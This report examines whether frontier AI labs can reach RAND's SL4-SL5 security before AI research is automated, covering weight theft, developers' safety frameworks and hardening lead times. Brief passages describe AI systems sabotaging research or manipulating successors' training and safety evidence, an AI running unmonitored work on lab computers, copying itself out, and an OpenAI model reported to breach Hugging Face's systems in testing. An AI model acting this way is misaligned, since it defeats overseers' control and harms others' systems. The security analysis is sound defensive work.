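# Will AI lab security be ready before AI research is automated?

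## What the two timelines measure and why their order matters

AI lab security means protecting an AI developer's models, research and computers from theft and sabotage. It matters most at the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable AI systems of their day. These companies also want AI systems to do more of their AI research. Defences that could withstand the best-resourced intelligence services will probably take years to build, and some forecasters expect AI systems to do the work of AI researchers before then.

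Security is mainly an expense and a nuisance if the defences are ready before AI research is automated. If automation comes first, the lab spends months or years with a system that can automate AI research, which a determined state can steal and may want more than almost any other target.

### What a thief gets

A language model consists of an architecture, which is the fixed plan of its calculations, and a very long list of numbers that the plan uses. Training starts with random numbers and gradually adjusts them, using an enormous collection of text, until the model performs well. The finished numbers are the model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, concentrates on them because they hold the result of all the computing power, data and developers' own methods that went into training. It cites training costs of $78 million for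 OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models.

A thief avoids nearly all of that. Running stolen weights requires the model's architecture, which an expert might infer from the weights, and enough computing power to generate answers. RAND put the cost of that computing in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also avoids most of the developer's safeguards. A company that runs its model on its own machines can monitor what customers ask, block some requests and close accounts. Someone who has the weights can run the model without these controls and train it further to remove any remaining tendency to refuse requests.

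Stealing a model's weights does not give the thief the know-how to build the next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, distinguishes weights, which their holder can use at once, from algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods behind a model. Secrets help only someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply them, but they then help with every model that person builds. Secrets are also far smaller. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, models the theft of a frontier model as moving about two terabytes out of a data centre, and the theft of a month's important secrets as moving about one kilobyte. A researcher can memorise a kilobyte, but two terabytes have to leave through a cable or on a disk, so the defender can watch for the transfer and slow it.

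A company cannot take back stolen model weights, because the thief can copy them onto machines that the company has no power to search or switch off. It also has no equivalent of changing a stolen password. Because the theft leaves the original file in place, the company may not notice for a long time. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

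### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

Calling a lab "secure" means little without specifying the attacker. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and catalogued 38 ways to gain access to model weights. It also sorted attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, each with a matching security level, SL1 to SL5.

| Attacker | Team | Duration | Budget | Matching protection |
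|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2: professionals looking for an easy opening | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most such efforts |
| OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer means but real access | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3: likely stops syndicates or insiders |
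| OC4: routine operations of leading state cyber services | 100 people from several professions, with state backing | One year | Up to $10 million | SL4: likely stops most of these operations |
| OC5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly stop most of these operations |

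The figures are upper limits, and the classes are points on a continuum. OC3 includes both disgruntled employees and ransomware gangs, which have little in common. RAND grouped them because robust defence against either takes about the same investment.

An OC5 operation has a hundred times the budget and ten times the team of an OC4 operation. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, and that only a handful of operations reach OC5. So whether a lab needs SL4 or SL5 depends partly on whether it is among some state's few highest-priority targets.

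RAND also makes a weaker claim for SL5 than for SL4. It says that an SL4 system "likely" stops most of the attacks in its class, but only that one could plausibly claim the same of an SL5 system. Some of the experts thought that RAND's measures for SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought that no system would ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Dean defines each level differently and more exactly, as a 95% chance of defeating an attempt to steal the weights in under two months, so two people who give a date for "SL5" can mean different things.

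The scale measures only protection. RAND's report states that the levels do not by themselves imply what security is required. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their extension of the framework to algorithmic secrets descriptive, because it helps to answer what an organisation would need *if* it wished to hold off a given attacker. Someone still has to judge which level, such as SL3 or SL5, a certain model warrants, and defend that judgement.

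### What "automating AI research" can mean

The other timeline, for automating AI research, is less precisely defined, because people who give dates for it often mean different degrees of automation.

At the least automated end, an AI system writes and corrects code while a person decides what to build and checks the result. Further along, a person gives the system a well-defined research task, such as testing whether a change to the training method helps, and the system writes the experiment, runs it and reports back. People still choose the questions and judge the answers. At the most automated end, the system also chooses the questions. Anthropic's chief executive has described a point at which "the current generation of AI autonomously builds the next", which is a reasonable description of this end.

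These degrees blend into one another, and a lab may be at different points for different kinds of work. Progress is also hard to measure. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ found that the task descriptions in O*NET, the occupational database economists commonly use to study automation, are far too broad to track AI research. The first task listed for research scientists in computing is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software. That description would stay the same whether a system could do a tenth of the work or nearly all of it.

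Speed-up figures are also ambiguous. "Ten times faster" may mean that a lab gets ten times as much research labour, or that AI itself improves ten times as fast. The two differ whenever something other than labour is scarce. If researchers already queue for chips to run their experiments, using AI to multiply the number of researchers by ten will mostly lengthen the queue. A lab could therefore automate much of its researchers' work and still make only modestly faster progress, in which case the stolen model would be less valuable than the degree of automation suggests.

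### Why a research model is a different prize

A chatbot's value comes from what customers will pay for it. Someone who steals it gets a product or a tool for misuse, and the product becomes dated as soon as the next model comes out. A model that can do AI research is valuable mainly inside the lab, where it produces better models and more efficient methods. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists a lab approaching fully automated AI research as a primary use case for SL5, because at that stage a model's economic value comes increasingly from internal research and less from serving customers. The document is a draft standard from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that brings together security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data-centre operators.

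Automating AI research also makes the distinction between weights and know-how less clear. Someone who steals a chatbot's weights still lacks the skill to build its successor, but someone who steals a capable research model gets some of that skill with it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued this at length in June 2024 in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Later writers tend to cite this chapter for the worry, though RAND had already warned that if AI advanced rapidly, sufficient security would require immediate investment. Aschenbrenner grants that stealing GPT-4 would have done China little good. He most fears the theft of an automated AI researcher just before an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI systems at a growing pace. A state that had been far behind could immediately use the copy to start its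 own intelligence explosion.

On this account, the victim loses time. A lead of one or two years leaves room to stop for six months and do more safety work, but a lead of one or two months doesn't, and both sides race. He also argued that no lab can put protection against states in place in the final year, because protecting weights at that level needs new hardware, differently designed clusters of chips and several rounds of trial and error. A lab that starts late will have to either press on and in effect hand the model over, or wait for the security work to finish and risk losing its lead. He thought protecting algorithmic secrets was even more urgent, since the labs were already working out the methods that later systems would use.

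Aschenbrenner's framing is heavily geopolitical, but his argument would apply to any capable thief. It rests on three separate assumptions, each open to doubt: that the stolen model speeds up research, that the thief has enough chips to run it at scale, and that the lab will get less warning than it needs to build its defences. He mostly asserts these without measuring them. He relies on one unnamed security expert for the claim that even a crash programme by private companies would probably fail against a top-priority Chinese effort.

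He also answers the complaint that strict security would slow the labs down. A 10% slowdown would hurt a lab that accepted it alone, he writes, but a country whose labs all accepted it would keep most of its speed and all of its secrets. The 10% figure is only an illustration, and is probably too low. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a 2025 post by an employee of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that people in the field badly underestimate the slowdown. According to the post, researchers wait for approvals, fewer of them can use the newest model, and some experiments become impossible because their output might reveal too much about the weights. The author expects safety research to suffer at least as much as other research, but still thinks strict security is worth the slowdown.

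A research model might be easier to guard in one respect. RAND assumed that frontier models must be online around the clock for customers, which limits how far a lab can isolate them. A model that works only for its own lab could run on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network. But Aschenbrenner expected a lab in a hurry to want to run its automated researchers on the chips that serve customers as well, because these will probably outnumber the chips used for training. That would put the weights on more machines with weaker protection.

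### The security gap

The security gap is the time between the arrival of a model that warrants a given level of protection and the day that protection is working. Suppose a lab's managers decide that any model able to run research projects by itself warrants SL4. They start work on SL4 today, and it will take 30 months. If such a model finishes training 18 months from now, the gap will be 12 months.

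Suppose also that the lab reached SL3 in month 10. During the gap it can probably stop a criminal gang or a disgruntled employee, but probably not a foreign intelligence service. If such a service copies the weights in month 21, the defences that start working in month 30 will protect the lab's later models but not the copied one.

The managers could have closed the gap by starting the security work a year earlier. They could still close it by finishing the model a year later, though they would lose a year's use of it. If they instead wait to start until month 12, when early results convince them that the model is coming, SL4 arrives in month 42 and the gap doubles to 24 months.

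The gap should be measured from when the weights exist, not from when the model goes on sale. The weights exist as a file from the end of training, and in partial versions before that, but a lab may keep its best research model to itself for months or never release it. A short gap isn't safe even if an OC4 operation takes a year, because the attacker can spend most of that year getting into the network before there is anything worth taking. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced groups of this kind go undiscovered for years, so the thief may already be inside when the model arrives.

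## Deciding what must be protected, and from which point on

A lab cannot set a security deadline until its managers decide what to protect and how capable a model must be to need that protection. The leading developers have published rules that partly settle the timing, but most take effect late, and some depend on what rivals do.

### Weights, secrets, integrity and computers

The model weights get most of the attention, but an attacker may also want to steal the lab's algorithmic secrets, tamper with its training and research, or use its computers. A defence against one of these attacks can leave the lab exposed to the others.

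Dean gives weights and secrets separate levels for this reason. His Weights Security Levels, WSL1 to WSL5, use the 95%, two-month standard described earlier. For his Secrets Security Levels, SSL1 to SSL5, he imagines ranking the lab's information from the past month by usefulness and taking the top 10 kilobytes of plain text. A lab meets a level if it has a 95% chance of preventing an attacker of the matching class from getting more than 1 kilobyte of that text.

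The difference in size explains why the defences don't carry over. To move two terabytes out in two months, a thief has to average about 390 kilobytes a second. A lab that holds all traffic leaving the data centre below that rate defeats a theft over the network by Dean's standard, but the same connection would let a kilobyte through in three milliseconds. (Dean writes that secrets need about a million times less bandwidth than weights. His own figures make it about two billion.)

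Employees can also carry secrets out in their heads. Dean assumes that around 1,000 people at a leading American lab have fairly broad access to recent insights, and guesses that 0.5% of them, or five people, are passing information to the other side. He takes that rate from spies among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project, so the analogy is loose. But his conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figure, because one spy among 200 people with access would make SSL5 almost impossible. Limiting outgoing traffic also doesn't stop employees from taking what they know to a job with a competitor.

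An attacker can also do harm without stealing anything. Someone who can change the training data, code or weights can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen input, or quietly sabotage experiments to slow research. Preventing this means controlling who may change what and keeping records that an intruder cannot edit. In an essay for IFP (the Institute for Progress, an American think tank), researchers behind RAND's report on weights list malicious modification and sabotage as threats separate from theft. They add that companies may neglect these threats because a backdoor that a foreign state plants for use in wartime does not affect the company's profits in peacetime.

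Tampering matters more once AI systems do the research, because a corrupted model may help train its successors. The saboteur could be the AI system itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes models that work throughout an AI company and so have the opportunity to manipulate both the training of later models and the evidence about whether those models are safe.

Finally, someone may misuse the model on the lab's own computers. A foreign intelligence service that gets into the lab's cluster could run weapons research there without copying the weights or finding its own computing power. An employee or an AI system could do something similar. Dean calls it "partial subversion" when an AI controls enough of the lab's computers to run unmonitored work, and people either don't notice or can't regain control without shutting the machines down. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its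 safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model already breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Keeping the weights inside the lab would not have prevented the breach.

These assets also have different deadlines. A lab works out its methods before it trains the model that uses them, so a thief can steal the secrets behind a research model before its weights exist. If managers set a single date for "SL5" based only on the weights, they will probably leave the secrets exposed during the months when the lab is producing the most valuable ones.

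### Which capability should set the deadline

A capability threshold can mark when a lab has to start work on a protection or when that protection has to be working, and the two dates differ by the time the work takes. If the lab in the earlier example starts its 30 months of work at a threshold that comes 10 months before the dangerous model, the security gap is 20 months. If the threshold is the dangerous capability itself, the gap is 30 months, unless the lab has done some of the work in advance.

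The earliest plausible threshold is a research assistant that works under direction. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement at about this point. A model meets it if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. A thief would gain something from such a model, but would still need skilled researchers to direct it. A company would also want to sell it widely, which is hard to combine with the isolation that SL5 demands. It is therefore sensible to start building strong defences at this point, but requiring them to be finished by then would be expensive.

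An automated coder, which takes over all the coding in AI development, comes later. Whoever steals one gets the equivalent of a large engineering staff but still has to supply the research ideas and the chips. An automated coder is easier to recognise than good research judgement, because a lab can test whether code works. How much protection it warrants depends on what limits the thief's research. If the thief already has good ideas and plenty of chips but too few engineers, stealing the coder could be worth nearly as much as stealing a fully automated researcher.

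A tenfold speed-up of research differs from other thresholds because it describes a model's effect rather than its skill. The effect depends on the lab's chips and staff as well as the model, so two labs with the same model could measure different speed-ups. A lab also has to use the model for some time before it can measure the speed-up.

In an online exchange in December 2024, one commenter asked for SL5 protection of the weights at a tenfold speed-up, and soon afterwards for the same protection of algorithmic secrets and against unauthorised use of the lab's computers. This commenter wanted SL5 whether the speed-up meant ten times the research labour or tenfold faster progress, but granted that the first is less alarming. Another commenter, who had worked in formal security, replied that labs would not get such protection. They argued that no measures, RAND's included, would keep a file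 in constant use safe from a top-priority state operation for two years. They added that, in their experience, clients who hear what a high level of assurance requires refuse to do it, then install something much weaker and treat it as equivalent.

The two commenters were partly arguing about different attackers. The first meant an attack that is among a state's three highest-priority cyber attacks of the year. The second at first took this to mean one of the state's three highest priorities of any kind. After learning what the first meant, the second commenter still thought it unreasonable to expect two years of protection.

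They were also using a stricter standard than Dean's. The first commenter wanted an 80 to 90% chance that the attack would fail over two years. A lab that faces twelve separate two-month attempts in that time, with a 95% chance of defeating each, has only a 54% chance of defeating them all. To reach 80 to 90%, it would need a 98 to 99% chance of defeating each attempt. The calculation is crude, because an attacker who gets a foothold in one attempt can use it in the next, but it shows that a lab could meet Dean's WSL5 and still fall well short of the first commenter's standard.

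The sceptical reply doesn't support a later threshold. If SL5 is out of reach, a lab that insists on it for a model that speeds up research tenfold has to give up the model. A lab that goes ahead without it should plan for the weights to be stolen. The second commenter preferred planning for theft, but doubted that labs would do that either, because they would have to admit that their defences were likely to fail.

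### What the developers have promised

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each tie their security requirements to at least one threshold for AI's ability to do AI research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has two, one for faster progress and one for full automation. OpenAI has a "High" threshold and a "Critical" one above it.

| Developer and version | AI research threshold | Security attached to it | How firm the promise is |
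|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automated research | Company plan: ambitious security research projects, and logging and analysis of all critical AI development. Industry recommendation: roughly SL4 | Voluntary; no commitment to follow the industry recommendation alone; promises of delay depend on rivals |
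| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026: acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | SL3 | A recommendation; the company may judge lower security adequate, for example if it matches that of similar models |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026: automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | SL4 | As above, with the condition that the whole frontier field must take it on |
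| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025: High | An assistant equal to a capable mid-career research engineer for every researcher | Controls that meet OpenAI's own "High" standard | No condition about rivals in the rule; a separate section deals with marginal risk |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025: Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | None specified; OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified the controls | As above |

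Marginal risk, in the last column, is the risk that one company's model adds to what other companies' models already pose. A company that uses this measure can justify weaker protection if a rival's equally capable model is easy to steal.

Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind ties SL5 to the full automation of AI research, although the SL5 Task Force's draft standard lists this as a primary use for SL5. Anthropic recommends that developers argue convincingly that stealing the weights would not make even users backed by top-tier states much more able to cause a catastrophe. It estimates that this "would likely mean" security of about SL4. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the recommendation, because SL4 covers only routine state operations, and a model that can replace an entire research staff seems likely to attract more than routine operations.

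Even a commitment to "SL4" is less specific than it sounds. Google DeepMind adopts the goals and principles behind RAND's security levels but not the concrete measures RAND lists for each, and it expects the measures to change. This flexibility is reasonable in a young field, and RAND did not offer its lists as a compliance standard. But an outsider cannot confirm that the company has reached a level by checking it against RAND's list.

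Google DeepMind justifies stopping at SL3 for the acceleration threshold by arguing that faster research will come more from models built into the company's workflows than from the model alone, so stolen weights would be worth less. That may be right, but it also means that much of the value is in the workflows, which consist of code and know-how that a thief can steal too. A security level that covers only the weights doesn't protect them.

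Anthropic's promises depend most explicitly on rivals. The 2025 version of its policy publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3 replaced that commitment. Under the current version, Anthropic will delay a model that crosses the research threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar one, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. A close race against a competitor with poor security meets neither condition, though that is probably when a delay would hurt the company most. Anthropic also writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

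The older commitments were less binding than many readers thought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post that accompanied the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. OpenAI's rules are also internal. A group of its own staff recommends safeguards, and leadership can accept or reject its recommendations.

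### Thresholds that come too late

A lab can confirm some of these thresholds only after the dangerous model is in use, which leaves no time to build defences. Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold requires that a model "has been used" to speed up AI development and that this has made progress substantially faster. One of OpenAI's tests requires progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. Three months at that pace would produce as much progress as fifteen months at the 2024 pace, and the weights would be worth stealing throughout. OpenAI partly makes up for this with an alternative test, a superhuman research-scientist agent, which it calls a leading indicator. Anthropic's test can also be met early, since the company counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

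Google DeepMind's early warnings, called alert thresholds, are meant to flag a model that may reach a critical capability before the company's next full assessment. That gives the company one assessment cycle's notice, a period that isn't tied to how long new security takes to build. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some mitigations before a model reaches a threshold. But the framework allows the company to wait until the model reaches it to decide on specific measures, which is too late for any that need new hardware or a different data centre.

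OpenAI's High threshold is the best placed of the five. OpenAI reasons that large security investments must be in place by the time a model reaches the Critical threshold, so the company must already have made significant progress on them when a model reaches the High threshold. But OpenAI has not specified the Critical controls, so its engineers can't know exactly what they should be working towards.

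OpenAI has already faced a Critical threshold in another field, cybersecurity. In August 2026 it announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. It had rated earlier models only High. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the company's work on stronger monitoring, alignment and containment as newly urgent, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold. The case is an imperfect precedent for theft, because the danger was what the model could do to other people's systems. But OpenAI went from a suspicion to a firm finding in less than a month, while it was still strengthening the safeguards.

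A lab can allow for this by setting the threshold well below the capability that worries it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, similarly argued that the threshold in Anthropic's rules for models that could help with weapons is supposed to include some margin, because the company raises its security only after it has made a decision about capability. Anthropic concedes that it may make sense to add thresholds for automated research that are earlier or easier to measure and that require less protection. Its March 2025 policy had one, a separate level for the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. The current policy has a single threshold for automated research, near the top of the capability scale.

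### How a vague threshold moves the deadline

A threshold that depends on judgement gives a busy lab a reason to delay security work. Google DeepMind does not specify how much faster progress must be to count as "substantially" faster. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. If progress at a lab were 50% faster than its historical rate, one manager might call that substantial, while another might want to see whether it lasts for another generation of models. If the security work starts only when they agree, each month of discussion delays it by a month.

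Anthropic has tried harder to define its threshold precisely, but this is difficult. It defines doubled progress as two years of progress at the baseline rate in one year. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power (more chips combined with more efficient methods) by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81, because the gains compound. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double progress. Anthropic also has to find it plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for much of the increase. That will be hard to establish while a lab is hiring quickly and buying chips.

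In April 2026 Anthropic clarified the definition after readers questioned its wording, and in July it changed it again. Under the July text, the company would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been, but the overall pace stayed level or slowed. Suppose that progress would have halved because good ideas were getting harder to find, and AI researchers brought it back to its old pace. AI would then be responsible for half of the lab's progress, and the lab would not have met the condition. (It could still meet the other one, the replacement of its whole research staff.)

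Anthropic reasons that a steady pace gives less cause to expect runaway growth. The change makes sense for that purpose, but it makes the threshold a poor guide to the risk of theft. A rival with similar resources and the same shortage of ideas could double its own pace with the stolen model. A lab worried about theft should ask how much the model would help the thief, which the lab's own overall rate of progress may not show.

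OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests common capability thresholds for all developers, based mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before going past each threshold, and at the first one OpenAI would concentrate on whether people can monitor the model. A shared number would leave less room for argument than "substantially". But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between labs and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that draws on TechCrunch. A model could therefore become much better at research without crossing a threshold. Outsiders also cannot verify the values that OpenAI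 has published.

Any definition will probably leave some room for judgement, so it makes sense to let less depend on that judgement. The IFP essay proposes developing the tools for SL5 now, without necessarily deploying them, so that a lab or a government can raise security quickly when it needs to. The threshold would then determine only when to activate the protection. Managers could still spend three months arguing about whether progress had doubled, and that delay would still add to the gap, but afterwards the lab would only have to activate the protection, not spend years building it.

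## Estimating how long the hardening takes

A lab that has chosen a threshold and a level of protection still has to estimate how long the work will take. That depends mainly on how far its current security falls short and how long the slowest missing measure takes. Published estimates for reaching SL5 range from about 12 months to about five years. Much of the difference arises because the estimates cover different work.

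### Where the labs stand now

Nobody outside the labs has publicly verified a frontier lab's security level, so the published figures are informed guesses. The most specific one comes from Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force. In her 30 May talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, that a few of the most advanced might be starting on SL4, and that some were at a much lower level. She noted that the labs' levels are not publicly stated anywhere.

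Earlier guesses are close to hers. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, put most labs between SL2 and SL3. In December 2024, Dean placed OpenAI and Anthropic at WSL2 and thought Google might be at WSL3. He assumed that around 1,000 employees could interact with the weights in their daily research, and that weak protection against insiders was keeping OpenAI and Anthropic at WSL2. The three estimates probably aren't independent, because few people work on this problem and they talk to one another.

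These figures are now well over a year old. Dean forecast that American labs would reach WSL3 during 2026. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by the Institute for Security and Technology about the project it hosts, says that current best practice at frontier AI organisations does not reach SL5, but it gives no levels for individual labs.

Some labs may not have reached even SL2. One of RAND's SL2 controls is to keep weights on servers and off local devices, but Thiergart mentioned that researchers sometimes still had weights on their own hardware and laptops. A lab where this happens hasn't finished SL2, and because RAND's levels are cumulative, it can't reach SL3 until it does, however advanced its data centre is.

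A single number also hides differences inside a lab. RAND considered five environments in which a model needs protection: training, research, internal use, service to customers over the internet, and installation on a customer's premises. A thief only needs to break into the weakest of these. A lab might truthfully describe its best data centre as SL3 while keeping a less protected copy of the model in its research cluster.

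Thiergart gave an example of how hard insiders are to stop. An engineer at Google, which many people regard as a leader in security, stole more than 500 documents on chip design. He took secrets rather than weights, but SL3 is meant to prevent this kind of attack.

### What SL5 demands

RAND's benchmark for SL5 puts the weights on a network with no outside connection, except for copies that serve customers. Even people with approved access must be unable to carry large amounts of data out of the room, and nobody works there unsupervised. The lab writes its own software and makes its own hardware, or gets them from an extremely reliable source. It also accepts longer breakdowns, because its engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault.

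The benchmark also calls for eight independent layers of security, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3. States can be far ahead of public knowledge, and a defender can't block a method it has never heard of, but independent layers can keep one such method from defeating the whole defence. *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk by Lahav and Nevo, who both worked on RAND's report, gives the example of TEMPEST attacks, which recover information from the electromagnetic radiation that electronic equipment gives off. The researcher Van Eck published the technique in 1985, but several states had used it since the Second World War. For four decades, nobody outside those governments could have designed a defence against it. Lahav and Nevo infer that states probably have other methods like this today.

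In 2024 RAND described SL5 as "currently not possible" and expected that a lab would need help from the national security community to put all the measures in place. SL5 did not require a scientific breakthrough, because RAND left out measures that need novel research or whose feasibility is unknown. But engineers still had to turn several of the measures it included into working products. One was a device that would hold a model's weights and answer queries without ever releasing the weights, much as existing hardware modules guard cryptographic keys.

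In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues published a draft standard that describes what a lab would have to build. It starts with an air-gapped network for training, research and internal use. The network can include several sites, such as a data centre and an office in San Francisco, joined by encrypted links. Each link passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

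The systems that work directly with the protected weights are in "weight enclaves" inside this network. Only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed can run there. AI models conduct research experiments in confined environments outside the enclaves. A physical limit on the outgoing connection prevents the weights from leaving quickly, even if every other defence fails.

This limit also obstructs legitimate work. An enclave must fit inside one facility, and any transfer too large for its outgoing connection has to travel on encrypted physical media, such as a disk. Labs that train a model across several data centres need to move a lot of data between them. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training may be infeasible under their rule, or may have to work very differently. They speculate that sites could train separately and exchange updates once a day on physical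 media.

The buildings follow parts of ICD 705, the US directive on facilities for highly classified information. They need shielding against radio emissions and entrances with two sets of doors, so an intruder cannot slip in behind an employee. The racks that process protected models need their own shielded enclosures. How much of the directive applies depends on whether the lab wants to protect only weights and cryptographic keys or also to prevent sabotage and the theft of algorithmic secrets.

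The draft's requirements are even stricter for AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models. Each accelerator should protect the model when an attacker controls the computer around it, taps the cables between chips or physically tampers with the chip. Data would be readable only inside the accelerator and encrypted on the way in and out. This is a stricter form of confidential computing than is commercially available. Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators still rely on the computer's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, and that commercial designs are not meant to withstand physical attacks. Current chips also have no defence against an attacker who combines several permitted operations to leak data that none of them would leak alone.

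The lab would sort staff into five tiers, from those who need only baseline checks to those whose history and references it verifies in interviews. Only the top tier could enter the protected areas unescorted, and even they would work in pairs. The lab would also screen all outside data for hidden attacks on its models, although nobody yet knows how to do this reliably against a sophisticated adversary.

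The draft focuses on measures that a lab has to plan years ahead, so it is not a complete list. Later revisions are meant to add many ordinary high-security controls, and will probably deal more directly with AI models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out of the lab.

### Which measures set the finishing date

A lab can work on many of these measures at once, so the slowest one determines when the lab finishes. Suppose, for illustration, that secure chips take 36 months, a shielded building 24, staff vetting 18 and new working rules 6. A lab that starts everything today finishes in 36 months, even if it cuts the vetting time in half. If it instead completes each measure before starting the next, it needs 84 months.

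RAND (2024) generally advises organisations to put one security level properly in place before spending heavily on the next. But it says a lab that must move up several levels within a few years may have to start the slowest measures early and work on them in parallel. A lab that completes SL3 and then SL4 before talking to chip makers is likely to lose years.

| Measure | Lead time | What makes it slow |
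|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies of the weights, fewer people with access, an insider-threat programme, tests by outside attackers | Mostly feasible within about a year, according to RAND in 2024 | Competition for staff time and management attention |
| Stricter working rules | Short to announce, uncertain to make effective | Lost productivity and resistance from staff |
| Deep vetting of staff | Uncertain; depends partly on governments | Slow clearance procedures, legal limits and a large foreign workforce |
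| Air-gapped sites and shielded buildings | Years of advance planning | Construction, and the difficulty of altering a finished data centre |
| Accelerators that protect weights on their own | Years | Chip design cycles and the labs' limited influence over suppliers |
| Reliable detection of poisoned data | Unknown | An unsolved research problem |

Chips are the most likely bottleneck for a lab that wants its researchers to keep using the newest accelerators. Thiergart and colleagues write that hardware security features take years to develop, and that a lab must get involved while the supplier is still designing the chip's architecture. A lab that requests a feature once the design is settled has to wait for another generation of chips.

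A lab may be able to get around this by restricting its accelerators to a fixed set of large code blocks that it has checked for leaks in advance, both individually and in combination. It would then depend much less on the chip maker, although the software would be harder to build. The restriction would probably suit running a finished model better than research, because researchers constantly change the code. If this approach worked, buildings would become the bottleneck.

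Builders are already putting up the data centres that labs will use at the end of the decade. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that these buildings are not on track to be secure against advanced state attackers, even as American operators plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Thiergart and colleagues think that labs cannot retrofit this kind of security at short notice. However, a lab could harden only one or two sites and keep its most sensitive models there, though it would then have less computing power for those models.

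Vetting is harder to schedule because no company fully controls it. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart argued that American security clearances take too long for the AI industry, and that an extremely high proportion of technical staff at many labs are non-US citizens whom the labs cannot replace. The five tiers of vetting in her task force's draft are meant to be the strongest a private company can manage, but the draft leaves open whether SL5 requires a government to take part. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025) suggests giving developers more access to government vetting programmes. That could happen quickly in an emergency, but it could also take years or never happen.

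A lab can reduce the vetting problem by giving fewer people access to its weights. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how far to go. Some insisted that no lab could secure its weights without drastically cutting the number of people with access, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND points out that well-designed software can help by letting researchers work with a model without being able to copy it.

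Culture probably affects when the work starts more than how long it takes. A manager can revoke access in an afternoon, but the restriction will inconvenience researchers every day afterwards. RAND's experts argued most about the SL4 and SL5 measures they expected to hurt productivity, collaboration and culture. Thiergart expects the strict compartments of secret government programmes to be too burdensome for AI companies, and doubts that top engineers would move to the desert to work beside a data centre. Her task force's plan for remote offices on the air-gapped network would spare them the move, provided that the links between sites can withstand attacks by a state.

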